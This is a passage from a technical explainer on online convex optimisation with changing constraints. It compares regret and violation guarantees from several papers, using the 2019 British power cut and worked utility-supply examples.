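NERC's objection applies to any rule that lets deviations cancel. Operators can erase an old deviation only by creating a new one in the opposite direction, which carries its own risk. The European shift of 0.01 hertz takes up a fifth of the normal range on one side, a small loss of margin in exchange for correct clocks. But a learning agent that tried to cancel a large shortage with an equally large surplus could cause a second emergency.

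### The British power cut of 9 August 2019

Before the power cut, National Grid ESO considered Britain's margins comfortable, with about 32,000 megawatts of generating capacity available for an expected demand of 29,000. Its reserves could cover a sudden loss of 1,000 megawatts, the output of the largest single source on the grid then.

At 16:52:33 lightning struck a power line north of London. Within about a second, the Hornsea offshore wind farm lost 737 megawatts of output and a steam turbine at the Little Barford gas plant lost 244, although neither should have reacted to the strike. Small generators on local networks also shut down, removing about 150 megawatts because of the strike and 350 because the frequency was falling so fast. The total loss was now 1,481 megawatts.

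The reserves stopped the fall in frequency at 49.1 hertz, 25 seconds after the lightning strike, and the frequency began to recover. Then a gas turbine at Little Barford failed and took away another 210 megawatts when no reserves remained. At 16:53:49, 76 seconds after the strike, the frequency reached 48.8 hertz and automatic switches disconnected 931 megawatts of demand, which cut off 1.1 million customers.

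Batteries helped during the power cut in Great Britain on 9 August 2019 by providing 472 megawatts of the backup. But stored energy helps in such an event only if it reaches the grid within seconds. National Grid ESO held 1,022 megawatts of its fastest reserves, and about 900 of those had reached the grid after half a minute. MacIver (2021), in *An analysis of the August 9th 2019 GB transmission system*, found that widespread disconnection could have been avoided if a higher share of the reserves had delivered power.

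The control room then ordered another 1,240 megawatts of power and other balancing actions, and the frequency was back at 50 hertz less than five minutes after the strike. This extra supply allowed the local network companies to reconnect customers, but it could not make up for the time they had spent without power, which was 15 to 45 minutes for most of them. About 60 trains had shut down when the frequency fell below 49 hertz, and half of them needed a technician to restart.

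The two events show that ranking harms by a long-run total can go badly wrong. If all 931 megawatts were off for 15 to 45 minutes, Britain's unserved demand was about 230 to 700 megawatt-hours. The European deficit was at least 160 times as large, but nobody was cut off. Mains clocks lost almost six minutes in the European case and less than seven seconds in the British one. Counting minutes outside the normal range would also give the power cut little weight, since it would use at most five of the 15,000 minutes allowed each year.

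### Where long-run balance is enough

Ding and Lavaei's argument holds where a resource can store energy or shift demand for it to another time. How long it can do so depends on the resource, and the times in the table are approximate.

| Resource | What can make up for a shortage | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Spinning machines | Earlier surplus | Seconds |
| Battery | Earlier surplus, minus losses | Hours |
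| Reservoir or fuel store | Energy saved earlier | Weeks or months |
| Electric car charging overnight | Later surplus | Until the driver leaves |
| Mains clocks and energy accounts | Later surplus | Weeks |
| Lights, trains, medical equipment | Nothing, once the power is off | – |

Some electricity use can be postponed. Suppose a driver needs 40 kilowatt-hours by morning and plugs in an electric car for eight hours at a 7-kilowatt charger. The utility can interrupt charging for two hours and still provide up to 42 kilowatt-hours in the other six. If customers can postpone up to D megawatt-hours of use in total, the upper edge of the window rises from s₀ to s₀ + D. The same holds for a supply chain whose customers accept late delivery. The increase lasts only until the deadline, because a surplus at noon doesn't help a driver who needed the charge by seven that morning.

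A utility needs more storage when shortages and surpluses alternate over a longer cycle. If it is short by 10 megawatt-hours in every hour of a twelve-hour night and has a matching surplus by day, it has to store 120 megawatt-hours, ignoring losses. If it is short by the same amount throughout the winter half of the year, it has to store 43,800 megawatt-hours, about twelve days of its average demand. A large reservoir might hold that much, but few utilities could afford batteries of that size. "In the long run" therefore has to mean a period short enough for the utility's storage to handle, but Ding and Lavaei's total covers the whole run, however long it is.

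If the utility has storage, it can include it in the model. The battery's charge becomes part of the state and carries over from one episode to the next, and g_t measures only the demand that the battery could not meet. The violations then already account for any surplus that was stored and used later. Using surpluses to cancel the remaining shortages would count energy that the utility no longer has, so those shortages should be measured with positive-part violation.

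## What the agent is compared with and how much constraints may change

Some constraints change so unpredictably that no agent can keep its total violation small. Suppose that in each round an agent picks a number x between 0 and 1, and a coin toss then decides whether the right number is 0 or 1. The violation g_t(x) is the distance between x and the right number. It is x half the time and 1 − x the other half, so the expected violation is ½x + ½(1 − x) = ½ whatever the agent picks. After 10,000 rounds the total is about 5,000, although every round had a decision with no violation.

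The coin's odds never change, so this constraint varies at random around a fixed average. Changing constraints of this kind are usually among the easier ones to handle, but here every decision has an average violation of ½, so no decision satisfies the constraint even on average.

The result depends on measuring violation as a distance, which is never negative, so violations in different rounds can't cancel. A utility could instead use one constraint for shortages and another for surpluses, with surpluses in some rounds offsetting shortages in others, and vice versa. An agent that always picks ½ would still be ½ short or ½ over in every round, but its net violation would typically be only about 50 after 10,000 rounds. This might be acceptable, but only if the utility has a large enough battery.

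### Limits on change

Theorems about changing constraints assume some limit on how much the constraints change or conflict. The most common assumption is that at least one action satisfies the constraints in every round. *Breaking the O(√T) Cumulative Constraint Violation Barrier while Achieving O(√T) Static Regret* (2026) calls this the standard "feasibility assumption".

If only shortages count, the utility has a common feasible point as long as demand never exceeds 195 megawatt-hours, the output of all three plants. If supply must be within 5 megawatt-hours of demand in either direction, a common feasible point exists only if demand varies by at most 10 megawatt-hours over the whole run. An hour with a demand of 148 permits supplies from 143 to 153, and an hour with a demand of 152 permits 147 to 157, so supplies from 147 to 153 are acceptable in both. Further hours can narrow this range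 but never widen it. In the coin example, no common feasible point remains once both sides have come up.

An ordinary daily cycle can break the assumption too. If demand alternates between 40 and 60 and supply must be within 5, the utility needs to supply 35 to 45 in one hour and 55 to 65 in the next. Any fixed supply breaches these limits by a total of at least 10 megawatt-hours every two hours. But a fixed rule can work, such as "supply the forecast plus a correction c", where the agent chooses c instead of the supply. If demand is always between 1 below and 7 above the forecast, c = 3 keeps supply within 4 of demand in every hour. Because the forecast accounts for the cycle, there is again a common feasible point, which no forecast could provide in the coin example.

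Some theorems also need a strict feasibility margin in every round. *Online Convex Optimization with Time-Varying Constraints* assumes that a single decision satisfies every round's constraint by at least some fixed amount. The paper considers this assumption natural when the agent can allocate no power or resources, which leaves every limit slack. For a utility that has to meet demand, allocating nothing is the worst choice, and the margin has to come from spare capacity. If supply must be within 5 of demand and demand stays between 147 and 153, a supply of 150 is always within 3 of demand, which leaves a margin of 2.

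Liakopoulos, Destounis and colleagues (2019), in *Cautious Regret Minimization*, point out that a constraint function that is never negative can't have a margin. A utility can keep surpluses from cancelling shortages by setting g_t to the size of the shortage, or to zero if there is none, but then no theorem that needs a margin applies.

A variation budget limits the total change instead. For each pair of consecutive rounds, take the decision at which the constraint function changed most, and add up these changes:

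V_g = Σ_t max_x |g_t(x) − g_{t−1}(x)|.

For the utility, V_g is the sum of the hourly changes in demand. The table gives V_g for six demand patterns over 10,000 hours. Supply must again be within 5 of demand.

| Demand | Common feasible supply | V_g | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 150 | Yes, margin 5 | 0 | Constant |
| Alternates between 147 and 153 | Yes, margin 2 | 60,000 | Cycle |
| One step from 150 to 180 | No | 30 | Rare switch |
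| Rises by 0.02 an hour | Only for the first 500 hours | 200 | Slow drift |
| Alternates between 40 and 60 | No | 200,000 | Cycle |
| 40 or 60 by coin toss | No | About 100,000 | None |

A demand pattern can have a small variation budget without having a common feasible point, and vice versa. V_g is also a poor measure of how hard demand is to predict. The regular cycle between 40 and 60 has twice the total change of the coin toss, but a utility could predict the cycle perfectly after two hours.

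Liu and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on structured constraints, define three regular patterns of change. Under slow drift, the constraint function changes by at most a fixed amount per round. In a cycle, it repeats exactly every P rounds. With rare switches, it stays constant except at K times, when it may jump by any amount. Real demand mixes these patterns, but an algorithm can test which one dominates.

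Their theorems also keep the assumption that one fixed decision satisfies the constraint with a margin in every round. This assumption excludes the cycle between 40 and 60, which a method for cycles ought to handle. It also fits poorly with one of their reasons for tolerating violations, which is that some rounds may have no acceptable decision.

### Why the best average reward is out of reach

Even with a margin in every round, an agent may be unable to do as well as a demanding comparator. Mannor and colleagues proved this with a small game. Nature makes each round easy or hard, and the agent picks a risky or a cautious action without knowing whether the round is easy or hard. (The paper uses the same payoffs but not these names.) In the long run, the average of g_t must not exceed zero.

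| Action | Easy round | Hard round |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | Reward 1, g_t = −1 | Reward 1, g_t = 1 |
| Cautious | Reward 0, g_t = −1 | Reward −1, g_t = −1 |

The cautious action satisfies the constraint with a margin of 1 in every round, so staying safe is easy. The hard part is earning as much as the comparator while staying safe. The comparator is the best fixed mix of the two actions in hindsight, and it has to satisfy the constraint only on average over the run.

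Let q be the share of hard rounds. A mix that takes the risky action with probability α has an average g_t of 2αq − 1 and an average reward of α − (1 − α)q. If at most half the rounds are hard, the comparator can take the risky action every time and earn 1 per round. If more than half are hard, the highest permitted α is 1/(2q), and its average reward is ½ + 1/(2q) − q, which falls to 0 when every round is hard.

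Mannor and colleagues' opponent plays hard rounds until risky actions make up at most three quarters of the agent's choices so far. Then it plays an equal number of easy rounds and starts again. If the agent's share of risky actions never falls to three quarters, the hard rounds continue forever and its average violation stays above ½.

Any other agent keeps reaching the end of an easy stretch. At that point half of all rounds have been hard, so the comparator's average reward is 1. The last hard stretch ended at least halfway through the run so far, and by then at least a quarter of the agent's choices had been cautious. The agent has therefore been cautious in at least an eighth of all rounds. Cautious actions never earn more than 0, so the agent's average reward is at most 7/8, one eighth below the comparator's.

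For example, suppose the first hard stretch lasts 1,000 rounds and the agent is cautious in 250 of them, earning a reward of −1 each time. Even if it takes the risky action in all 1,000 easy rounds that follow, it earns 1,750 − 250 = 1,500, while the comparator earns 2,000. The agent's g_t add up to −500, and it could have used that slack for risky actions earlier if it had known that easy rounds were coming.

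The theorem shows that in some games an agent is unable both to earn as much, on average, as a comparator that satisfies the constraint only on average over the whole run, and to keep its own average violation from staying above zero. It does not rule out either goal alone, and with other payoffs or limits the agent may be able to match the comparator's reward. The result holds even for net violation, so counting only the positive parts cannot help the agent.

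This short proof gives only one eighth. Mannor and colleagues also worked out the highest reward an agent can guarantee when there is a single constraint. Nature can split a run into stretches with different shares of hard rounds, and the agent can guarantee only the average of the comparator's rewards for the separate stretches, under the split that makes this average lowest. Mathematically, this guarantee is the convex hull of the comparator's reward function. In this game, the worst split is into entirely hard and entirely easy stretches, which gives 1 − q.

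| Share of hard rounds, q | Comparator's reward | Highest reward an agent can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| ¼ | 1 | 0.75 |
| ½ | 1 | 0.5 |
| ¾ | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

When half the rounds are hard and half are easy, the agent can guarantee only half of what the comparator earns. Mannor and colleagues proved that no continuous target above the convex hull is attainable. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) proves the same limit without requiring continuity, wherever the shares of hard and easy rounds are rational numbers, as they are in this example.

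An agent that knows the length of the run can face the same kind of dilemma. *A New Benchmark for Online Learning with Budget-Balancing Constraints* (Braverman, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an example by Immorlica and colleagues called "spend or save", which can be applied to a reservoir. Suppose the reservoir holds enough water to run a turbine at full output for half of a T-hour run. Electricity sells for ½ in the first half of the run and for either 1 or nothing in the second.

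If the price rises, the best fixed plan is to run at half output throughout, which earns 3T/8. If the price falls to zero, the best plan is to run at full output until the water is gone, which earns T/4. An agent that must choose before it knows the later price does best by using three quarters of its water in the first half. In either case it then earns T/16 less than the best plan for that case, a shortfall of 625 over 10,000 hours. Using more water in the first half would increase the shortfall if the price rises, and using less would increase it if the price falls.

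### Comparators that satisfy every round's constraint

Most later work avoids the impossibility by using a weaker comparator, the best fixed action that satisfies the constraint in every round. Against this comparator, agents can keep both regret and violation sublinear even when the constraints change arbitrarily. But low regret is then much less impressive, because the agent is allowed to violate the constraint in some rounds and the comparator is not.

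In Mannor and colleagues' game, a mix that satisfies the constraint in hard rounds can take the risky action at most half the time. When half the rounds are hard, this mix earns ¼ per round. An agent compared with this mix can therefore have no regret while earning half of what it could guarantee and a quarter of what the best mix would have earned.

A single unusual hour can make the comparator a poor benchmark for a utility. Suppose demand is 150 megawatt-hours in every hour except one, when it is 190, and only shortages count as violations. A fixed decision that satisfies every hour's constraint has to commit 190 in every hour, which costs $4,235 an hour, compared with $2,585 for 150. A utility that did this for over a year would waste $1,650 in almost every hour and still have zero regret and zero violation, about as good a result as a theorem could guarantee. If demand in the unusual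 hour were 200, no comparator would exist and a regret bound of this kind would guarantee nothing.

Liakopoulos and colleagues warn that guarantees of this kind can be "fairly loose", and that an opponent can disqualify a comparator by causing even a small violation. In their simulated advertising problem, the comparator that kept to its budget in every round did up to 85% worse than one that kept to it only over the whole run. The gap widened in longer runs, because a longer run is likely to contain a higher peak price and the stricter comparator's bid has to stay within budget even at that price.

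Castiglioni, Celli and colleagues (2022) object in *A Unifying Framework for Online Optimization with Long-Term Constraints* that a comparator that satisfies each round's constraint goes "against the basic idea of long-term constraints". The objection is reasonable if surpluses make up for shortages, because the comparator should then be allowed to use them too. If they do not, the every-round comparator is the right kind of decision to learn from, and its only weakness is that it cannot adapt.

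Yu, Lee and Lee use the same basic algorithm for random and arbitrary constraints, but when the constraints are arbitrary, the comparator must satisfy them in every round. This change is easy to miss, and it means that two similar-looking regret bounds can guarantee very different rewards.

### Comparators that balance over a window

Liakopoulos and colleagues use a comparator between the two extremes. It is a fixed decision whose constraint values g_t sum to zero or less over every window of K consecutive rounds. If K = 1, the decision must satisfy the constraint in every round, and if K = T, it only has to satisfy the constraint in total over the whole run. They prove that regret against this comparator and net violation can both be sublinear whenever K grows more slowly than T.

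Longer windows make the guarantees weaker. The agent can accept more regret to reduce violation, or the reverse. If it treats them equally, both are of order K^(1/3)·T^(2/3). The table applies this to 10,000 hours with the single peak of 190, ignoring constants.

| Window K | Comparator's supply | Its cost per hour | Bound on regret and violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 190 | $4,235 | 464 |
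| 24 hours | 151.7 | $2,635 | 1,339 |
| 168 hours | 150.2 | $2,592 | 2,561 |
| 10,000 hours | 150.004 | $2,585 | 10,000 |

A window of one day removes almost all of the waste but makes the bound about three times as large. The last bound equals the number of rounds, so it is trivial, as it must be given the impossibility result.

A utility could set K to the number of hours its storage can bridge, but the window restricts only the comparator. The agent's violation is still a net total over the whole run, so the agent could run short for weeks, longer than the storage can bridge, and make up for it later.

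A longer window does not always let the comparator do better. In a three-round example from Liakopoulos and colleagues, an advertiser may spend an average of 10 per round, and the price per unit is 10, then 0, then 8. If the advertiser has to stay within budget every round, it can buy 1 unit per round. With windows of two rounds it can buy 2 per round, because both windows include the free round. With a single window of three rounds it can buy only 5/3 per round. Doubling the window length never hurts the comparator, though, because staying within budget over each of two consecutive windows means staying within budget over both combined.

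Braverman and colleagues divide the T rounds into non-overlapping windows of w rounds each. The comparator can choose a new mix of actions in each window, as long as it spends no more than that window's share of the budget. They prove regret of order T/√w + √(wT), ignoring logarithmic factors, and show that no algorithm can do better in general. With T = 10,000, this expression equals 2,000 when w = 100. It exceeds 10,000 when w = 1, because the comparator can change its mix every round, and when w = 10,000, because the comparator can spend its whole budget early.

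They derive this from a more general measure of how uneven the comparator's spending is. The measure is the amount of spending that would have to move to make it even, times the number of rounds it would have to move. In the reservoir example, the plan that uses all the water in the first half would have to move T/4 units by T/2 rounds, so its measure is T²/8. For a comparator that only shifts spending within a day, the measure is at most 24T. Agents can match any comparator for which the measure grows more slowly than T². The result covers a single budget and an action that uses none of it, so it suits a reservoir better than a utility that has to serve its customers every hour.

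### A guaranteed fraction of the best reward

Another approach keeps the comparator that satisfies the constraint only on average, but guarantees the agent only a fraction of its reward. Suppose a safe decision satisfies every round's constraint by a margin ρ, while the comparator may violate it by up to 1 in some rounds. A mixture that plays the comparator with probability λ and the safe decision otherwise has an expected violation of at most λ − (1 − λ)ρ in each round, which is zero when λ = ρ/(1 + ρ). With this λ, the mixture satisfies every round's constraint in expectation, so an agent can match it. If rewards are never negative, the mixture earns at least a fraction λ of the comparator's reward.

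*Best-of-Both-Worlds Policy Optimization for CMDPs with Bandit Feedback* (Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues, 2025) proves such a result for constrained Markov decision processes. An episode of H steps can breach the constraint by up to H, so the fraction is ρ/(ρ + H), up to a constant. Net violation is of order √T. A 2024 algorithm by Stradi and colleagues achieved the same result with full feedback, but the newer one needs only bandit feedback.

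The fraction cannot exceed one half, because ρ is at most H. With 24 steps per episode and a margin of 1, it is 4%. The theorem also requires ρ to be at least T^(−1/8)·H·√112 for a single constraint. Even with the largest possible margin, meeting this condition requires at least 157 million episodes, or about 430,000 years at one episode per day. For shorter runs, the paper proves bounds of order T^(3/4) on regret and violation, but it measures regret against a policy that satisfies the constraint in every episode.

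If ρ shrinks to zero, so does the fraction. Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues prove a violation bound that holds without a margin, but the share of the reward they can guarantee still depends on the margin.

The value of a guaranteed fraction of the best reward also depends on where rewards start. Suppose the utility's reward is the amount it saves compared with running all three plants at full output, which costs $4,535 an hour. The commitment that is best on average costs $2,585 an hour, a saving of $1,950. With a margin of 0.1 and a largest possible breach of 1, the agent is guaranteed 9% of this saving, or $177. It may therefore still spend as much as $4,358 an hour, hardly less than the $4,535 it would spend if it learned nothing and ran every plant at full output.

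Chiefari, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *Online Resource Allocation With General Constraints*, guarantee a fraction ρ/(1 + ρ) of the reward of even the best sequence of decisions, where the decision may change every round. But their agent sees each round's reward and constraint before it acts, so in the coin example it would look at the coin first. This assumption fits an advertiser who bids on one request at a time, but not a utility that commits its plants a day ahead.

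### Comparators that move with the constraints

A comparator that can change from round to round avoids the waste of committing 190 megawatt-hours for one hour. The most demanding such comparator makes the best decision in each round among those that satisfy that round's constraint. In Mannor and colleagues' game, it takes the risky action in easy rounds and mixes both actions equally in hard ones. With equal numbers of hard and easy rounds, it earns ½ per round, which is twice as much as the fixed mix that satisfies the constraint in every round and is the most an agent can guarantee.

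In general, an agent can match such a comparator only if the comparator does not move too much. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Simultaneously Achieving Sublinear Regret and Constraint Violations for Online Convex Optimization*, measure this movement by the *path length* V_x, the sum of the distances between the comparator's consecutive decisions. They note that an opponent who sees the agent's decision can always place the best decision a fixed distance away, so the path length grows in proportion to T and no algorithm can match the comparator.

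If V_x and V_g are both sublinear, Liu, Wu and colleagues prove bounds of order √(T·V_x) or V_g on regret and √T or V_g on net violation, whichever is larger in each case. They don't assume a common feasible point or a margin, so the result covers two demand patterns that most theorems exclude. If demand rises by 0.02 megawatt-hours an hour for 10,000 hours, V_x and V_g are both 200, and the bounds are about 1,400 for regret and 200 for violation, ignoring constants. For the single step from 150 to 180, they are about 550 and 100. The bounds give no useful guarantee for the cycle between 40 and 60 unless the agent chooses a correction to a forecast instead of a supply.

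*Bandits in Flux* (Si Salem, 2026) extends moving comparators to agents that choose among a handful of options with bandit feedback. It proves net violation of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, and a regret bound that depends on either the path length or the total change in losses, whichever gives the smaller bound. The total change can be much larger than the path length when the losses of all options rise and fall together, because the best option stays the same. The path length can be much larger when two options with almost equal losses take turns being the best, because the comparator moves in every round while the losses hardly change.

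A complete switch from one option to another adds 2 to the path length. With ten switches in 10,000 rounds, the regret bound (again ignoring constants) is about 450 if the agent knows the path length in advance and about 2,100 if it does not. Unlike Liu, Wu and colleagues, Si Salem assumes that one mix of options satisfies the constraint with a margin in every round. Si Salem warns that even rare violations can have serious effects, but the paper bounds only net violation.

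Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues take the opposite approach in their 2026 paper on bandit problems. They keep the fixed comparator that satisfies the constraint only on average, and they bound positive-part violation. They instead limit C, the total distance of the constraints' averages from one fixed set of values. With full feedback and a margin in every round, regret and violation are both of order √T + C. These bounds are compatible with the impossibility result because C can be proportional to T when constraints change arbitrarily.

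C suits short disturbances better than lasting shifts. If average demand is 30 megawatt-hours higher than usual in 100 of 10,000 hours, C is 3,000 for any given commitment. If average demand instead rises by 30 megawatt-hours halfway through and stays there, C is 150,000, although V_g, computed from the averages, is 30.

With bandit feedback on the constraints, the violation bound stays at √T + C but the regret bound grows to √T + C√T. On a scale where no breach exceeds 1, a C of 100 over 10,000 rounds makes the regret bound larger than 10,000, so the bound is useless. The agent has few observations of the options it rarely chooses, so a few unusual readings can mislead it about them. Spending more rounds trying every option at the start can lower the regret bound to about 2,000, but it raises the violation bound from 200 to 1,100. Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues conjecture, but have not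 proved, that when C is about √T, no algorithm can always keep both regret and positive-part violation at order √T.

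## How an online learner keeps total violation small

In most of the algorithms behind these guarantees, the agent puts a price on breaches and adjusts it as it learns. The price is the *dual variable* λ_t, also called a virtual queue. After each round, the agent makes two updates:

x_{t+1} = x_t − η · (slope of f_t + λ_t · slope of g_t)

λ_{t+1} = [λ_t + γ·g_t(x_t)]_+

The first update is a *gradient step*. It moves the decision a short way in the direction that most reduces the cost f_t plus the weighted constraint. If the result is outside the physical limits, the agent takes the nearest decision inside them. The second update raises the constraint's weight after a violation and lowers it when there is slack. The step sizes η and γ set how fast the decision and the weight change.

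One more megawatt-hour reduces the utility's shortage by 1 and costs $30 while its second plant has spare capacity. The combined slope is therefore 30 − λ, where λ is the price of a shortage, so the utility cuts supply when λ is below $30 and raises supply when λ is above $30. Here are four hours with η = ½, γ = 2 and a starting price of zero.

| Hour | Price λ_t | Committed | Demand | g_t | Next commitment | Next price |
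|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 160 | 150 | −10 | 160 − ½(30 − 0) = 145 | [0 − 20]_+ = 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 145 | 160 | 15 | 145 − ½(30 − 0) = 130 | 0 + 30 = 30 |
| 3 | 30 | 130 | 150 | 20 | 130 − ½(30 − 30) = 130 | 30 + 40 = 70 |
| 4 | 70 | 130 | 150 | 20 | 130 − ½(30 − 70) = 150 | 70 + 40 = 110 |

Since taking the positive part never lowers a number, λ_{t+1} ≥ λ_t + γ·g_t(x_t) in every round. When we add up these inequalities over T rounds, the intermediate prices cancel. With λ_1 = 0, this leaves λ_{T+1} ≥ γ·Σ g_t, or

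Σ g_t ≤ λ_{T+1}/γ.

In the table, the sum is 45 and the limit is 110/2 = 55. The difference of 10 is the surplus from the first hour, which the utility lost when it reset the price to zero.

So an agent that keeps its price from growing too large also keeps its net violation small. But the inequality does not limit positive-part violation. If demand is 140 megawatt-hours in hour 5 and 150 in hour 6, the utility commits 150 in hour 5 and 190 in hour 6. The surpluses of 10 and 40 reduce the net violation to zero, even though customers went without 55 megawatt-hours in hours 2 to 4.

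Dividing the price by γ gives the largest net shortage over any run of hours ending at the current hour. The value of 55, for example, is the total shortage of hours 2 to 4. *Constrained Online Learning with Noisy Constraint Values* uses the highest value this quantity reaches as a separate measure, called *budget violation*. It equals the capacity of the smallest lossless battery that, starting full, would have covered all of the utility's shortages.

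### What keeps the price down

The usual proof relies on a strict feasibility margin. Suppose some decision satisfies every constraint with a margin of ρ, and its loss is at most F higher than that of any other decision. In any round where the agent is at or above its limit, switching to this decision lowers the penalty term by at least λρ. Once λ is above F/ρ, this reduction is larger than any increase in loss, so the gradient steps move toward decisions with slack and λ tends to fall. If γ is 1/√T, a λ of about F/ρ corresponds to a net violation of about F√T/ρ.

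This is why many bounds have the margin in the denominator. Chiefari and colleagues prove such a bound for an algorithm that does not need the margin as an input, but the constant is large. With the margin and the paper's scale factor M both equal to 1, and a 5% chance of failure, the bound exceeds the number of rounds, T, until T reaches about 55 million.

Yu and colleagues remove the margin when constraints vary at random around a fixed average. Their agent subtracts a small amount R_t from its running balance in every round, whether or not there was slack. The sum of g_t then equals the final balance plus the total subtracted, and they choose R_t to keep both small. The expected regret is of order √T against a comparator that has to satisfy the constraint only on average, and the expected net violation is of order √T·log T.

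### Counting only breaches

To control positive-part violation, the agent can replace g_t with [g_t]_+ in both updates. Yuan and Lamperski did something similar for fixed constraints. The price then never falls, and if it starts at zero, it equals γ times the positive-part violation.

In the example, the two versions start to differ in hour 5, when the utility has a surplus of 10. A surplus now has no effect on the price, which stays at 110. The penalty also has no slope, so the utility considers only the cost and cuts its commitment to 135. In hour 6 it is 15 short, so it raises its commitment to 175 and the price rises to 140. In general, supply falls gradually until there is a shortage, then jumps. These jumps get larger as the price rises unless the step size shrinks.

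Over these six hours, the new version has a positive-part violation of 70, compared with 55 for the old one, so clipping the constraint does not by itself reduce shortages. Clipping also breaks the proof, because a function that is never negative has no margin, and so nothing forces the constraint's multiplier down. Bounding the multiplier requires a different argument.

For years the best results of this kind for arbitrary constraints had regret of order √T and violation of order T^(3/4). Guo, Liu and colleagues reached those rates in *Online Convex Optimization with Hard Constraints* (2022), with an algorithm that solves a separate optimization problem in every round.

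### An exponential penalty

Sinha and Vaze (2024), in *Optimal Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints*, reduced the violation to order √T·log T with one gradient step per round. They first scale the problem so that no breach and no difference in cost exceeds ½ per round. Let Q_t be the positive-part violation up to round t, in these units. The agent then runs ordinary gradient descent on a single *surrogate cost*,

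f_t(x) + w_t·[g_t(x)]_+, where w_t = e^(Q_t/(2√T)) / (2√T).

The weight w_t is the slope of Φ(Q) = e^(Q/(2√T)) − 1, which measures how serious the accumulated violation Q has become. One regret bound for the surrogate cost gives both guarantees in three steps.

First, Φ gets steeper as Q grows, so its increase in round t is at most w_t·[g_t(x_t)]_+, its slope at the end of the round times the violation in that round. This product is the penalty term in the agent's surrogate cost.

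Second, the comparator satisfies every constraint, so it incurs no penalty. The agent's regret on the surrogate cost is therefore its ordinary regret plus its total penalty, which is at least Φ(Q_T).

Third, gradient descent with shrinking steps keeps regret below √T times the largest slope it meets, which here is at most 1 + w_T. Write E for e^(Q_T/(2√T)), so that w_T·√T = E/2. Combining the three steps gives

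E − 1 + regret ≤ √T + E/2, or E/2 + regret ≤ √T + 1.

Since E is positive, regret is at most √T + 1. Regret is at least −T/2, because the agent beats the comparator by at most ½ per round. So E is at most T + 2√T + 2, and taking logarithms gives Q_T ≤ 2√T·ln(T + 2√T + 2). Because E grows exponentially with Q_T, a limit of order T on E contributes a factor of only log T to the limit on violation. For 10,000 rounds, this limit on Q_T is about 37% of the largest possible total violation.

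The formula requires the agent to know T. In *Optimal Anytime Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints*, the penalty rate depends on the current round instead.

The exponential penalty is weak at first, with a starting weight of 0.005 when T = 10,000. If the cost and the constraint are equally steep and pull in opposite directions, the agent turns back only when the weight reaches 1. This requires a Q of about 1,060, which takes more than 2,000 rounds even if the agent breaches the constraint as badly as possible. Vaze and Sinha (2025), in *O(√T) Static Regret and Instance Dependent Constraint Violation*, proved that the method can have a violation of order √T·log T even when a decision is a single number and neither the cost nor the constraint changes. An agent that remembered where the limit was could stop breaching such a constraint after one round.

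### Projecting onto the constraints seen so far

Vaze and Sinha's algorithm takes all past constraints into account. Let S_t be the set of decisions that satisfy every constraint revealed up to round t. The agent takes a gradient step on the cost alone and then moves to the nearest point of S_t. Each new constraint can only remove decisions, so each set lies inside the one before.

Regret is of order √T, as in ordinary gradient descent, because the comparator lies in every S_t and moving to the nearest point of a convex set never takes the agent farther from any point in the set. The decision x_t satisfies all earlier constraints, so it can violate only the new one. If the constraint function rises by at most G per unit of distance, the violation is at most G times the distance from x_t to S_t. Total violation is at most G times the sum of these distances.

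When only shortages count, S_t is the range from the highest demand so far to the utility's maximum of 195. In the four hours of the first table, the utility would commit 160 in the first hour, 150 in the second and 160 after that. It would be short once, by 10 megawatt-hours, compared with a total of 55 for the primal-dual method. Later shortages can occur only when demand exceeds its previous high, and they cannot total more than 195.

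Vaze and Sinha also prove a constant bound on violation when the sets are spheres or boxes whose sides are parallel to the axes. Two towns with separate supplies and no line between them give such a box, because each town's demand limits only its own supply. A shared fuel limit would add a slanted edge. For other shapes, the bound depends on the sequence of sets and may be large, so they also give a version that switches to the exponential penalty if the violation grows too much.

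*Breaking the O(√T) Cumulative Constraint Violation Barrier while Achieving O(√T) Static Regret* (Balasundaram, Mahendran and Vaze, March 2026) shows that when each decision consists of two numbers, the total violation is at most of order T^(1/3), whatever the shape of the allowed set. Suppose a new constraint pushes the agent by a distance p, and let w be the length, inside the old set, of the line through the agent's new position at right angles to the push. The constraint then removes at least a triangle of area pw/2 from the set and shortens the set's perimeter by at least √(p² + w²/4) − w/2.

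A push of 0.1 where the set is 1 wide removes an area of at least 0.05 but may shorten the perimeter by only 0.01. Where the set is 0.1 wide, the same push may remove only 0.005 of area but shortens the perimeter by at least 0.06. The set starts with a limited area and perimeter, so large pushes must eventually stop. Together, the two limits keep the sum of p^(3/2) over all pushes below a constant, where p is the length of a push. If all T pushes are equal, each is at most of order T^(−2/3), and their sum is at most of order T^(1/3). With the paper's constants, total violation over 10,000 rounds is at most about 86 times the largest possible breach, compared with a limit of about 3,700 times for the exponential penalty.

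*A Geometric Approach to Constrained Online Learning* (Sarkar and Sinha, 2026) then proved a bound of order √T for any number of dimensions. The proof uses the theory of *self-contracted curves*, according to *Nested Convex-Body Chasing for Online Optimization with Evolving Feasible Sets* (Sarkar and Chakrabartty, 2026). As a point moves along such a curve, it never gets farther from any place it will visit later. A walk along three sides of a square is not self-contracted, because the walker is farther from the end after the first side than at the start. These curves are useful here because of a theorem discussed in *Self-contracted curves have finite length* (Stepanov and Teplitskaya, 2017), which says that a self-contracted curve in a bounded region can't be infinitely long.

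An agent that only moves to the nearest point of each new set follows such a path, because every later position lies inside the current set. Its total violation therefore stays below a constant when it has no costs to reduce. Steps taken to reduce costs disturb the path, and their combined length is of order √T, the same order as the violation bound.

### Chasing the shrinking set

A drawback of the bound from self-contracted curves is that its constant can be as large as d^(d/2), where d is the number of values in a decision. For a utility that schedules 24 hourly supplies at once, d is 24 and d^(d/2) is about 4 × 10^16.

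Sarkar and Chakrabartty reduce this factor to about √(d·log d), or 9 for the same schedule if constants are ignored. They use a result from a different problem, *nested convex-body chasing*, where a point must stay inside a shrinking set while moving as little as possible. Good chasing methods keep the point well inside the set, so that later cuts are less likely to force it to move. But as Vaze and Sinha had pointed out, this ignores costs, which may be lowest at the edge of the set.

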